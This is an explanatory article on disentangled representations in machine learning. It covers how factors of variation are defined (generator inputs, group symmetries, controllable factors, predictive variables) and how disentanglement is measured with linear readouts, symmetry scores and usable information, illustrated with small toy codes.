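# Disentangled Representations of Abstract Factors and How Disentanglement Is Measured

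## Representations, factors and readouts

In machine learning, a disentangled representation is an encoding of data that separates the factors that explain how the data vary. For natural images, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as examples. For sentences, tense would be a factor. Most neural networks turn their input into long vectors of numbers in which such factors may be present but mixed together. Separating them could make a network fairer and easier to interpret, and reduce the number of examples it needs to learn a new task. Researchers have proposed many tests for disentanglement, but *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) notes that there is no unanimously accepted definition of it.

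### From factors to a code and back

The usual account starts with the process that makes the data. In the notation of *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), a generator g turns the factors z into an observation, x = g(z), and an encoder r turns the observation into a vector, c = r(x), called the representation or code. For example, if a program draws a white square on a black background, the factors are the square's size and position, g is the program, and x is the grid of pixels. The encoder is normally a neural network. People call its representation learned because training adjusts the network's weights until it does some task well, instead of someone writing the encoder's rule by hand.

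Each number in the code is a coordinate, so in the code (0.9, −0.3) the first coordinate is 0.9. A code may have more coordinates than there are factors, and one factor may need several. Carbonneau and colleagues use an angle as an example. A single number from 0 to 2π jumps at the end of each full turn, while the angle's sine and cosine together change smoothly throughout.

A readout, or probe, is a function f that takes the code and estimates a factor, such as the size of the square. Researchers fit it on examples whose factors they know and then test it on other examples. A linear readout uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, with a threshold if the factor is binary. For instance, if the two coordinates are width plus height and width minus height, half their sum is a linear readout of the width.

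Fitting a readout requires knowing the true factors, which are unknown for most data, so much of the research relies on images made with known factors. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites*, a set of small black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. Burgess and Kim (2018) released the *3D Shapes Dataset*, which contains coloured three-dimensional scenes. Cars3D consists of renderings of car models from *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed and colleagues, 2015). For MPI3D, Gondal and colleagues photographed real objects on the end of a robotic arm (*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, 2019).

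| Image set | Factors, with the number of values each takes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | two joint angles of the arm (40 each), the object's shape (6), colour (6) and size (2), colour of the background (3), height of the camera (3) | 1,036,800 |
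| Cars3D | three factors, among them the car model and its rotation (24) | 17,568 |

In the first three datasets, every combination of factor values appears exactly once, so the number of images is the product of the numbers of values each factor can take. Knowing the value of one factor therefore gives no information about another, which is rarely true of natural data.

MPI3D also comes in two simulated versions, one crude and one nearly indistinguishable from the photographs. Gondal and colleagues trained 270 networks across the three versions. Networks trained on simulated images gave much poorer codes for the photographs than networks trained on the photographs. Simulation was more useful for choosing a training method and its settings. Choices based on results in simulation beat random ones on the photographs 72% of the time with the realistic version and 78% with the crude one. Results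 on rendered shapes therefore help somewhat in predicting which methods will work on real images, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular trained encoder will.

All 270 of those networks were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An ordinary autoencoder joins an encoder to a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the code. Its encoder maps each image to one point, whereas a VAE's encoder gives a distribution over plausible codes, as a diagram in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows. In the common version, this distribution has a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate. During training, the VAE draws a value at random from the distribution and passes it to the decoder. The training objective is the accuracy of the reconstruction minus a penalty for each coordinate,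 ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which grows as the distribution moves away from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A coordinate that keeps mean 0 and variance 1 for every image has no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and variance 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.7 and gives the decoder a fairly precise number. The variance describes uncertainty about a coordinate. Because no term in the objective involves the factors, the variance describes uncertainty about the square's size only if that coordinate corresponds to size.

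### Information in bits

Tests of codes often use entropy, a quantity from information theory that measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. The entropy of a variable s is H(s) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over its possible values and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Each dSprites image has 4,096 pixels, but choosing an image at random only means choosing one of 737,280 combinations of factors, so the entropy is about 19.5 bits.

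The mutual information I(s; c) = H(s) − H(s | c) measures how much knowing c reduces uncertainty about s, where H(s | c) is the average entropy of s that remains once c is known. If s is a fair coin flip, the mutual information is 1 bit when c is a perfect copy of s, about 0.53 bits when c is a copy that is wrong one time in ten, and 0 when c is an unrelated coin flip.

Mutual information doesn't measure how easily information can be extracted. An encoder that sees only the image cannot add information about the factors that the image lacks, so no code can have higher mutual information with the factors than the raw pixels do. But a weighted sum of pixels is a poor way to tell an object's shape, and a good encoder makes such information easier to extract. Eastwood and colleagues compare raw images with a slightly noisy copy of the factors. They expect the raw images to do worse than the noisy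 copy when the readout is linear, but better once the readout is powerful enough.

### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, sought a code without starting from a list of factors. The code had to meet three criteria: each unit is either 0 or 1, the input can be reconstructed from the code, and the units are statistically independent. Such a code is factorial, meaning that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. For each unit, a second network learns to predict its value from all the other units, while the unit is trained to be unpredictable. Schmidhuber hoped that each unit would learn to extract its own "abstract concept" from the input. His example was a picture of several objects that move independently. Neighbouring pixels of one object depend on each other, so they should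 not be represented by separate parts of the code, but the positions of different objects should be. In the abstract of a later talk, Schmidhuber described the result as a "disentangled code".

Two decades later, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made explanatory factors central to *Representation Learning*. In an image, they wrote, light sources, shapes and materials interact, and a shadow can look like an edge where no object has one. They distinguished disentangling from invariance, a similar goal. An invariant code for recognising objects would discard the lighting, while a disentangled code stores it separately from the other factors because a later task may need it. They advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, but left open how to turn that advice into a training objective.

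Yoshua Bengio gave a more testable version in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), where a representation disentangles the factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, can predict them. Ideally, the transformation depends on only a few elements of the representation. Bengio argued that this has a practical benefit, because a network learning a new task could then focus on the few elements that matter for it.

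### Bengio's 2017 sentence

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) says that a good representation disentangles abstract factors in the sense that "there exist a simple transformation" of it that "can select the information about a single factor", meaning "its value or uncertainty about it". The representation comes from a learning agent's encoder, which reads each new observation together with its own previous output, so the representation covers the recent past as well as the present. An attention mechanism then picks a small part of it for the agent to reason with. The paper is a theoretical proposal and reports no experiments.

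The words "there exist" make this a claim about the code, however it was produced. One suitable function is enough, and a researcher may use labelled examples to find it. An encoder trained without labels can therefore meet the condition, even if researchers need labels to tell which parts of its code represent which factors.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "simple", which Bengio does not define. Without some limit on complexity, raw pixels would qualify, because some very complicated function computes an object's shape from them. The 2013 version gave linear functions as an example and stated a preference for functions of a few elements. The 2017 sentence does neither, so a code that spreads the size of a square over a thousand coordinates might satisfy it without meeting the earlier ideal. Elsewhere in the 2017 paper, Bengio describes factors as "a few axes or dimensions" of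 the representation space, which suggests single coordinates, but also lets the attention mechanism pick "elements or projections", and a projection can combine many coordinates.

Selecting a factor also requires more than making it predictable. A function that returned the entire code would leave the size of the square perfectly predictable but would select nothing. Strictly, the output should contain the size and leave out the position, which for independent factors means that it has zero mutual information with position. If large squares tend to be on the right, no function can meet this requirement, because an output that gives the exact size also gives some information about the position.

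To speak of "a single factor", we must first decide what the factors are. The consciousness prior, a preference for variables that can be combined a few at a time into true or useful statements, is partly an account of which variables count as factors.

The transformation may return a factor's value or the uncertainty about it. Suppose fog covers the picture, and the pixels leave an 80% chance that the square is large. A readout of the value returns "large". A readout of the uncertainty returns the belief, which is the whole probability distribution, 0.8 for large and 0.2 for small. Later in the paper, Bengio adds a further possible answer, that the factor is unobserved. Bengio uses "or" loosely in the original sentence and does not settle whether a code must provide both the value and the belief or whether either is enough.

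Bengio went further in the 2013 paper, speculating that people internally represent both the most likely interpretation and their uncertainty about all the factors jointly. He gave the example of a listener with a weak grasp of a foreign language, who does not commit to one meaning of an ambiguous word until something forces a decision. Joint uncertainty can include links between factors that separate beliefs about each factor omit. If the fog leaves only two equally likely possibilities, a small square on the left or a large one on the right, then size and position each have even odds. Those separate odds omit the fact that a small square must be on the left and a large one on the right.

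### Five toy codes

These distinctions are easier to handle with codes small enough to write out in full. Let s be the size of the square, 0 for small and 1 for large, and let p be its position, 0 for left and 1 for right. Each is set by an independent fair coin toss, so the four possible pictures each have probability ¼. The table gives the vector that each of five codes assigns to each picture.

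| Code | Coordinates | small, left | small, right | large, left | large, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s, p | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated | s + p, s − p | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Duplicated | s, s, p | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| XOR | s XOR p, p | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| One-hot | one for each picture | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

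The separate code is what most people picture when they hear the word "disentangled". The rotated code stores the sum and the difference of the two factors. Its four points form the same square as before, tilted by 45 degrees and somewhat larger. Eastwood and colleagues use a related code as a test case, a linear mixture in which every coordinate carries the same amount of information about every factor.

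The duplicated code stores the size twice. Carbonneau and colleagues report Ridgeway and Mozer's argument that allowing redundancy makes a network easier to train, because more than one arrangement of the code will work.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first coordinate of the XOR code is therefore 1 for a small square on the right and for a large square on the left. Schmidhuber explained that his predictors had to be nonlinear because a linear predictor could not detect a relation of this kind.

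In the one-hot code, exactly one coordinate is 1, and its position identifies the picture. Bengio, Courville and Vincent associate such codes with clustering algorithms, which assign each input to one of a fixed number of groups. A one-hot code grows quickly as factors are added because it needs a coordinate for every combination of their values. For twenty binary factors it needs 1,048,576 coordinates, while a separate code needs 20.

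All five codes give the four pictures four different vectors, so each code as a whole holds the full bit about size and the full bit about position. The codes differ only in how they arrange that information. Statistical independence does not single out the separate code either. The XOR code's two coordinates are independent fair coin tosses and together determine the picture, so it meets all three of Schmidhuber's criteria as fully as the separate code does. However, its first coordinate alone does not help in guessing either the size or the position.

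## What counts as an explanatory factor

Whether a code separates the factors depends on which variables count as factors. The XOR code looks mixed only because size and position were chosen as the factors. If the factors were position and "size XOR position", the XOR code would hold each in its own coordinate, and the separate code's size coordinate would mix the two. Researchers have defined factors as the inputs to the program that generated the data, as parts of the world that change separately, as things an agent can control, and as variables that are useful for making predictions.

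### Inputs of the program

The dSprites pictures have five factors because the program that drew them takes five inputs. Defining factors as the program's inputs makes testing easy, since whoever runs the program knows the true factor values for each picture.

The definition doesn't extend to photographs, because no such program made them. Even for synthetic data, it depends on which program someone wrote. One program could toss a coin for size and a coin for position. Another could toss a coin for position and a coin for "size XOR position", work out the size, and draw the square. Both would produce the same four pictures equally often, so nobody could tell from the pictures which program made them. Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, mention a general result that one cannot identify the factors from data without side information or further assumptions.

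### Parts of the world that change separately

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed defining factors by transformations instead of by the program's inputs. They took the idea from physics, where the study of symmetries has explained conservation laws and predicted new particles. A symmetry is a change that leaves certain properties of a thing the same. For example, an apple moved from a table to a bag is still an apple.

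The definition uses group theory. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the transformation that does nothing, an inverse that undoes each transformation, and the result of doing any transformation after another. Some groups are a direct product of smaller ones, written G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. Each transformation in G then combines one transformation from each smaller group, chosen independently, and the order in which they are applied does not matter.

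Let w be a state of the world, such as a small square on the left, and let c(w) be the code that the encoder computes from a picture of it. The code is disentangled with respect to G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation t in G has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart, so c(t·w) = t·c(w). Mathematicians call this equivariance.
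3. The space of codes splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, where the transformations in Gᵢ affect only Zᵢ.

A stronger version, the linear disentangled representation, also requires every counterpart to be a linear map (multiplication by a matrix). Higgins and colleagues expect this to help an agent learn more efficiently how its world changes.

Their example is a grid world containing one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and reappears on the opposite side when it leaves the grid. It can also change colour in steps around a circle of hues. With N columns, N rows and N hues, there are N³ states. The group is G = Gₓ × Gᵧ × G_c, where Gₓ contains the horizontal moves, Gᵧ the vertical moves and G_c the colour changes.

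Higgins and colleagues trained a type of VAE on pictures of such a world. The model learned a code with one coordinate roughly proportional to each of horizontal position, vertical position and colour. They consider this an acceptable approximation to the definition, but the code loses the circular structure. A step to the right normally raises the first coordinate a little, but a step to the right from the last column leads back to the first and lowers the coordinate a lot, so no single matrix can produce both changes.

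A linear code can instead place the N columns around a circle, storing column x as the pair (cos(2πx/N), sin(2πx/N)). With four columns, the pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a step to the right is always a quarter turn, including the step from the last column to the first. Treating rows and hues the same way gives a code of six numbers.

One number per factor is not enough for a linear code. In such a code, each step to the right multiplies a single coordinate by some constant a. Since N steps return the object to its starting point, aᴺ must equal 1 unless the coordinate is always zero, and the only possible real solutions are 1 and −1. If a is 1, every column has the same value, and if a is −1, the coordinate only distinguishes odd columns from even ones. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz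 and Filliat, 2019) states a stronger theorem for a grid world without colour, that any linear disentangled code with two coordinates must be constant. The proof overlooks the case a = −1, so two coordinates can in fact distinguish up to two positions along each axis, but no more. Four coordinates are enough to distinguish every position.

The definition allows a subspace to have any number of coordinates and does not require the subspaces to line up with the coordinates. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) also allows both. The rotated code from the toy examples therefore qualifies, because flipping the size always moves its points along one diagonal and flipping the position always moves them along the other. The XOR code does not qualify for the split into size and position, because flipping the position moves the code along different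 diagonals depending on the size, between (0, 0) and (1, 1) for a small square and between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for a large one.

For rotations in space, the symmetry definition gives different factors from the program's inputs. A program can take three angles as inputs, one for each axis, and so have three factors. But transformations from different parts of a direct product give the same result in either order, and rotations about different axes do not. If an arrow points along the z axis, a quarter turn about the x axis lays it along the y axis, where a quarter turn about y has no effect. In the opposite order, the turn about y lays it along the x axis, where the turn about x has no effect. Because the result depends on the order, the group of rotations is not a direct product of rotations about x, y and z. Orientation is therefore one factor, and a single subspace has to hold all of it.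 A code can still separate orientation from colour. According to Pfau and colleagues, this difficulty does not show up in existing image sets of 3D objects because they cover only a limited range of elevations.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a code giving every state the same vector meets even the linear version of the definition, because the counterpart of each change can leave the vector as it is. The definition therefore needs a separate requirement that the code retain the information about the state. It also covers only reversible changes. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of an agent eating an item, which may be irreversible, and note that placing an obstacle in the grid world breaks the group structure near the obstacle. The scale of a dSprites shape also fits the definition badly, since the largest shape has no next size up. *Algebras of actions in an agent's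 representations of the world* (2023) proves that the original framework is restricted to groups and extends both equivariance and disentanglement to other kinds of action.

### Which decomposition?

The main objection to the symmetry definition is that a group can often be decomposed in several ways, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. The toy pictures have four transformations: do nothing, flip the size, flip the position, or flip both. This group is the product of size flips and position flips, but also of size flips and double flips. Under the second decomposition, the XOR code is disentangled. A size flip changes only its first coordinate, and a double flip changes only its second, because flipping both factors leaves their XOR the same. The separate code is entangled under this decomposition, since a double flip changes both coordinates.

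In the grid world too, the group may decompose into parts that mix colour with position, which Higgins and colleagues call clearly undesirable. Even horizontal position may split further. In a cycle of six columns, moving three columns changes whether the column number is odd or even but not its remainder after division by 3, while moving two columns does the reverse. Being odd or even would then count as a factor. (Higgins and colleagues use four columns, but a cycle of four has no such decomposition.) Some freedom in choosing the decomposition is useful. If a task depends only on where the object is, position can be one factor with a two-part subspace.

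Higgins and colleagues reply that the structure of the world makes one decomposition natural, and that an agent can find it by acting and noticing what stays the same. Gravity, for instance, could help an agent distinguish vertical movements from horizontal ones. They leave the method for finding the decomposition to future work and assume in the rest of the paper that a useful one is given.

Pfau and colleagues found a partial answer that doesn't require actions. If you carry an arrow across the surface of a globe from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without turning it relative to the surface, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. When data combine two such spaces, such as the orientation of an object and the direction of the light, carrying an arrow around a loop can turn it from one direction to another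 within the same space, but never from a direction in one space to a direction in the other. Their algorithm, GEOMANCER, searches for sets of directions that stay separate in this way. It correctly split synthetic data into up to five parts.

The method needs the correct distances between data points. Pfau and colleagues tested it on images of a 3D rabbit model under varying orientation and light. Its average error was 0.024 radians when it was given the true orientation and light, compared with about 1.26 for chance. It did no better than chance when the same numbers were put through a random linear mixing. The error was 1.25 from pixels and 1.30 from the code of a β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier penalty on its coordinates. The guarantee also requires that carrying an arrow around a closed path can change its direction. This doesn't happen on a flat grid, so the method would not separate the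 grid world's columns from its rows.

### Does learning the symmetries require interaction?

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that still images cannot be enough. Suppose repeating an action changes an object's colour from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, but from red to blue to green and back to red in another. Both worlds can produce exactly the same collection of pictures, so no learner can tell from the pictures which change in the code should correspond to the action. It needs transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture.

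The argument shows less than the paper's title suggests. Reordering the colours changes what an action does to the colour, but colour still changes separately from position. A code that represents colour and position separately is therefore disentangled in both worlds, though the action changes the code differently in each. One of the paper's methods relies on this, since it trains the encoder on still images and then uses transitions only to learn how actions change the code. The argument is stronger for the linear version. With four or more hues, the order determines where each hue must lie on the circle, so an encoder that is linear for one order can fail to be linear for another.

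*Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework* (2021) relies on assumptions instead of interaction. It proves that three conditions, on the model, the group structure and the data, are together sufficient for a representation to meet the group definition of disentanglement. Adding constraints based on these conditions to existing VAEs improved the models' scores on five datasets.

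Interaction alone does not determine the decomposition either. For the linear version, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built Forward-VAE, which represents each action by a matrix and learns to predict the next code by multiplying the current one by that matrix. They supplied the split themselves by fixing most of each matrix in advance, so that horizontal moves could change only the first two coordinates and vertical moves only the last two. The learned matrices came very close to the ideal rotations. When the network learned the entire matrices, the code was still linear, but it no longer separated horizontal from vertical position.

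Later methods also vary in how much the designer specifies. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), the designer lists the coordinates that each action should not change, and training penalises any change in them. In *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025), the network learns which part of the code a transformation should change. *MIRROR* (2026) looks for symmetries in recorded robot data. It fixes linear maps in advance and learns encoders and decoders to go with them.

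### Measuring distance from the linear definition

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) turned the linear definition into a score, D_LSBD, in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*. Their method encodes a set of pictures produced from one starting picture by known transformations, then undoes each transformation within the code. If the code is equivariant, all the results land on the same point. The score is their average squared distance from their mean, so zero is the best possible value.

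For four columns that wrap around, the circular code gives (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Turning these back by zero, one, two and three quarter turns puts all four at (1, 0), so the score is 0. If a code instead places the columns along a line, at (−1.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), the same turns give (−1.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). The average squared distance of these points from their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), is 0.75. It was 1.25 for the original points around their own mean, so undoing the moves removed only 40% of the spread.

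In general, the right subspaces and matrices are unknown, and the full definition takes the lowest value over all linear disentangled choices. Tonnaer and colleagues implemented an approximation for factors that behave like rotation around a circle. For each factor, it works as follows:

1. From each code, subtract the average over all values of that factor with the other factors held fixed. This removes whatever the factor does not affect.
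2. Find the two directions in which the remaining points vary most, and keep only those.
3. Undo the known rotations in this plane, trying different whole-number speeds, since the code might go around twice while the object goes around once.
4. Keep the speed that gives the smallest spread.

The average over factors is an upper bound on the true score. The procedure requires knowing the group and which transformation produced each picture. It therefore measures how well a code fits a chosen decomposition, not whether that decomposition is a good one.

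Tonnaer and colleagues tested codes on three image sets, each with two circular factors that take 64 values, such as the position of a square that wraps around the edges. Standard VAE methods scored poorly. A VAE with the score added to its training objective did very well, even with transformation labels for only a limited number of image pairs. MIG and SAP, two older scores that reward storing a factor in a single coordinate, stayed low even for these good codes, as expected, since a circular factor needs two coordinates. Forward-VAE scored 0.012 on its original grid world, but Tonnaer and colleagues could not get reasonable results from it on their own images. They left out the traditional disentanglement datasets because those lack a clear group structure, so their results don't show how well the score would work on the data most of the field uses.

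### What an agent can change alone

Factors can also be chosen according to what an agent can control. *Independently Controllable Features* (Emmanuel Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2017) defines a controllable factor as one that some policy, a rule for choosing actions, changes without changing any others. For example, if an agent can push an object without disturbing the rest of the room, the object's position is a controllable factor.

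One method trains an autoencoder and a policy for each coordinate of its code. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and selectivity. If an action changes coordinate k of the code by Δcₖ, the selectivity of that coordinate is |Δcₖ| / Σⱼ|Δcⱼ|, averaged over the action's possible outcomes. It equals 1 when only coordinate k changes. Because the policies and the encoder are trained together, the code comes to reflect what the agent can do.

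Suppose one action flips the size of the square, a second flips its position and a third flips both. For each action and each of the five toy codes, the table gives the selectivity of the best coordinate, averaged over the four pictures.

| Code | Flip size | Flip position | Flip both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Rotated | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Duplicated | ½ | 1 | ⅓ |
| XOR | 1 | ½ | 1 |
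| One-hot | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

The rotated code scores badly here, although it satisfies the symmetry definition, because selectivity is measured on single coordinates. Duplicating a factor also halves the score for that factor.

The table also shows that what an agent learns from acting depends on its available actions. This complicates the claim that acting reveals the natural decomposition. An agent that can either flip the size alone or flip both factors at once does best with the XOR code. If all three actions are available, the separate code and the XOR code tie, since each allows two policies with perfect selectivity. Someone must still choose suitable actions, or the agent's body must happen to provide them.

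*Independently Controllable Factors* (Thomas, Pondard and colleagues, 2017) reported larger experiments. In the simplest, an agent moved a small square around a 12-by-12-pixel grid. The code learned the square's horizontal and vertical position separately, whereas an ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the picture equally well without separating them. The method still worked when, up to half the time, the environment ignored the chosen action or replaced it with a random one. With two handwritten digits that the agent could move separately, training for selectivity alone, without any reward for reconstruction, recovered all four position coordinates.

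Thomas and colleagues also tried a small maze with six actions: the four usual moves, a duplicate of "up", and a diagonal move down and to the left. The network assigned both "up" actions to the same feature and did not create a significant separate feature for the diagonal. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because, with four straight moves and one diagonal, horizontal and vertical features explain more of the actions than any alternative would.

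Defining factors by what an agent can control leaves out many things that explain how data vary. The position of the sun affects nearly every outdoor photograph, but no agent can move it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses changes that the environment or other agents cause. They treat control as one kind of causal relation, so a definition based on causal variables in general would also cover factors that an agent cannot control, such as the sun's position.

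A fixed list of coordinates is also a poor fit for scenes whose objects come and go. If coordinate 3 holds the colour of the circle, its value is unclear in a scene with two circles or none. Another difficulty is the binding problem, which is how to represent a red circle and a blue square without confusing them with a red square and a blue circle. Separate detectors for red, blue, circle and square would respond identically to both scenes. Thomas and colleagues experimented with letting a network generate a vector that names a factor in the current scene. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) based its version of selectivity on such generated factors. Thomas and colleagues say a fundamental problem of representation remains.

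### Variables in short, predictive statements

The abstract for the Microsoft talk *From Deep Learning of Disentangled Representations to Higher-level Cognition* presents two ways for an agent to discover abstract concepts. One is through controllable factors, and the other is through the consciousness prior, which favors short statements that are true or useful.

Bengio gives the example of predicting whether a pile of blocks will fall on or off a table. This may be easy, although even people find it very hard to predict where each block will land, and predicting the future pixels would be extremely difficult. "Off the table" is a good candidate for an abstract factor. Defining factors as the inputs to a simulation would miss it, because it follows from the blocks' positions. Defining them by independent control would also miss it, because no one can change whether the blocks are off the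 table while leaving all of their positions alone.

A preference for short predictions can also decide between the separate code and the XOR code. Suppose that from one picture to the next, size and position each change with probability 0.1, independently. Someone who knows the current size can predict the next one with 90% accuracy, and the same is true of position. But "size XOR position" changes whenever exactly one of them does, which happens 18% of the time, so it can be predicted with only 82% accuracy. The separate code is therefore better. If size and position often changed together and position rarely changed by itself, the XOR code could be better. The choice of code then depends on how often each change happens, and not only on which changes are possible.

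Predictability alone is not a sufficient criterion. Bengio points out that a learner rewarded only for accurate predictions would choose trivially predictable things, such as a wall that never changes colour. He suggests rewarding variety in what the learner attends to, and ultimately using the agent's success at its tasks, but leaves the right objective open. The paper therefore describes what useful factors should be like without giving a complete procedure for finding them.

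Bengio posted a revised version of the paper in December 2019. It keeps the falling blocks and repeats the sentence about a simple transformation almost word for word. It no longer suggests combining the prior with the one for independently controllable factors, and it emphasizes concepts that people express in language more than the original did. It also links the proposal to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which a few pieces of information at a time become available to the rest of the brain.

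The largest addition is a mathematical form for the prior. Bengio now assumes that the joint distribution of the variables V₁, …, Vₙ is a product of functions, P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = (1/Z) Πⱼ fⱼ(Sⱼ), where each Sⱼ contains only a few of the variables and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a sparse factor graph. The word "factor" has a different meaning here, referring to the functions fⱼ that link variables rather than to the variables themselves. Bengio adds that most of these functions should express strong dependencies, so that some variables in a group can be confidently predicted from the others. A sentence has a similar form because it usually relates a few concepts in an informative way.

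In the revision, disentangled variables also need not be statistically independent. "Knife" and "fork" are separate concepts, but a sentence that mentions one often mentions the other. On this view, the links between factors are part of the reason to represent them, whereas Schmidhuber's factorial codes were meant to have none. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, combine the sparse graph with the causal view. They propose that each high-level variable should be causal and correspond to a word or phrase, and that a link can mark which of its variables are causes and which are effects. They also propose that a change in the data should originate in one or a few variables or links.

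## What counts as a simple transformation

Without the word "simple", Bengio's 2017 sentence would count even raw pixels as disentangled, because a lookup table could recover the factors from them. A table that lists all 480,000 pictures in 3D Shapes with their factors is an error-free function from pixels to factors. A similar table would work for an encrypted copy of the pictures.

Researchers who study language models have run into the same problem. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They showed that if different sentences always produce different vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that researchers should measure this information with the most accurate probe available,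 however complex, because a weaker one underestimates it. But by that measure no encoder can improve on the original text, so they also called for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

### A linear limit

The most common limit is to allow only linear readouts. A standard score for them is R², which is 1 minus the readout's mean squared error divided by the variance of the factor. A perfect readout has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. The table gives the best linear R² for the five toy codes.

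| Code | Size | Position | Size XOR position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rotated code passes because half the sum of its coordinates is the size, s = (c₁ + c₂)/2, and half their difference is the position. Linear R² therefore cannot distinguish it from the separate code. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about R² in general, that it measures whether a code contains the factors up to a linear mixture and added constants, not whether each factor has its own coordinate. In the paper's tests on artificial codes, R² remained reliable when the factors were correlated, when the code had more coordinates than factors, and when the code was pure noise, but not when the code left factors out.

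The XOR code fails for size. A linear classifier would need a weighted sum of the coordinates that is above some threshold at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the square is large, and below it at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the square is small. But both pairs of points have the same midpoint, (½, ½), where the sum would have to be above and below the threshold at once. A linear classifier can therefore get at most three of the four pictures right. R² is still 0, because neither coordinate is correlated with size.

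The one-hot code has a linear readout for every function of the factors. The readout weights each coordinate by the desired answer for its picture. For example, c₂ + c₃ equals "size XOR position". All 16 ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the four pictures are linear in this code, so we can learn almost nothing about how it represents size from the fact that size has a linear readout. The raw pixels of the toy pictures can behave the same way. If the large square covers the small one on each side, one pixel is white only for "large, left" and another only for "large, right", and their sum gives the size. Requiring a linear readout excludes more when there are many more pictures than coordinates. In dSprites, for example, most labellings of the pictures cannot be written as a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixels.

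### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, extended the idea from linear readouts to any set V of allowed readouts. Each readout f in V takes a code c and returns a probability f(s | c) for each value of the factor s. The remaining uncertainty about s is the lowest average surprise that any allowed readout can achieve:

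H_V(s | c) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(s | c)

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty, I_V(c → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s | c), where H_V(s) is the uncertainty of the best allowed readout that ignores the code. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the factor, up to a constant factor.

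Suppose V consists of logistic readouts, which turn a weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The XOR code then has 0 bits of usable information about size, even though a linear classifier gets three out of four pictures right. A logistic readout that is confident about those three pictures is also confident in the wrong answer for the fourth, and the penalty outweighs the gain, so the best readout always gives even odds.

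Replacing the first coordinate of the XOR code with c₁ XOR c₂ gives the separate code, which has 1 bit of usable information about size. Both codes have 1 bit of mutual information with size. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages already determine the enemy's plans, but decrypting them makes the plans much easier to predict. A good encoder similarly makes the information in pixels easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measures usable information because a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a variable but little usable information about it.

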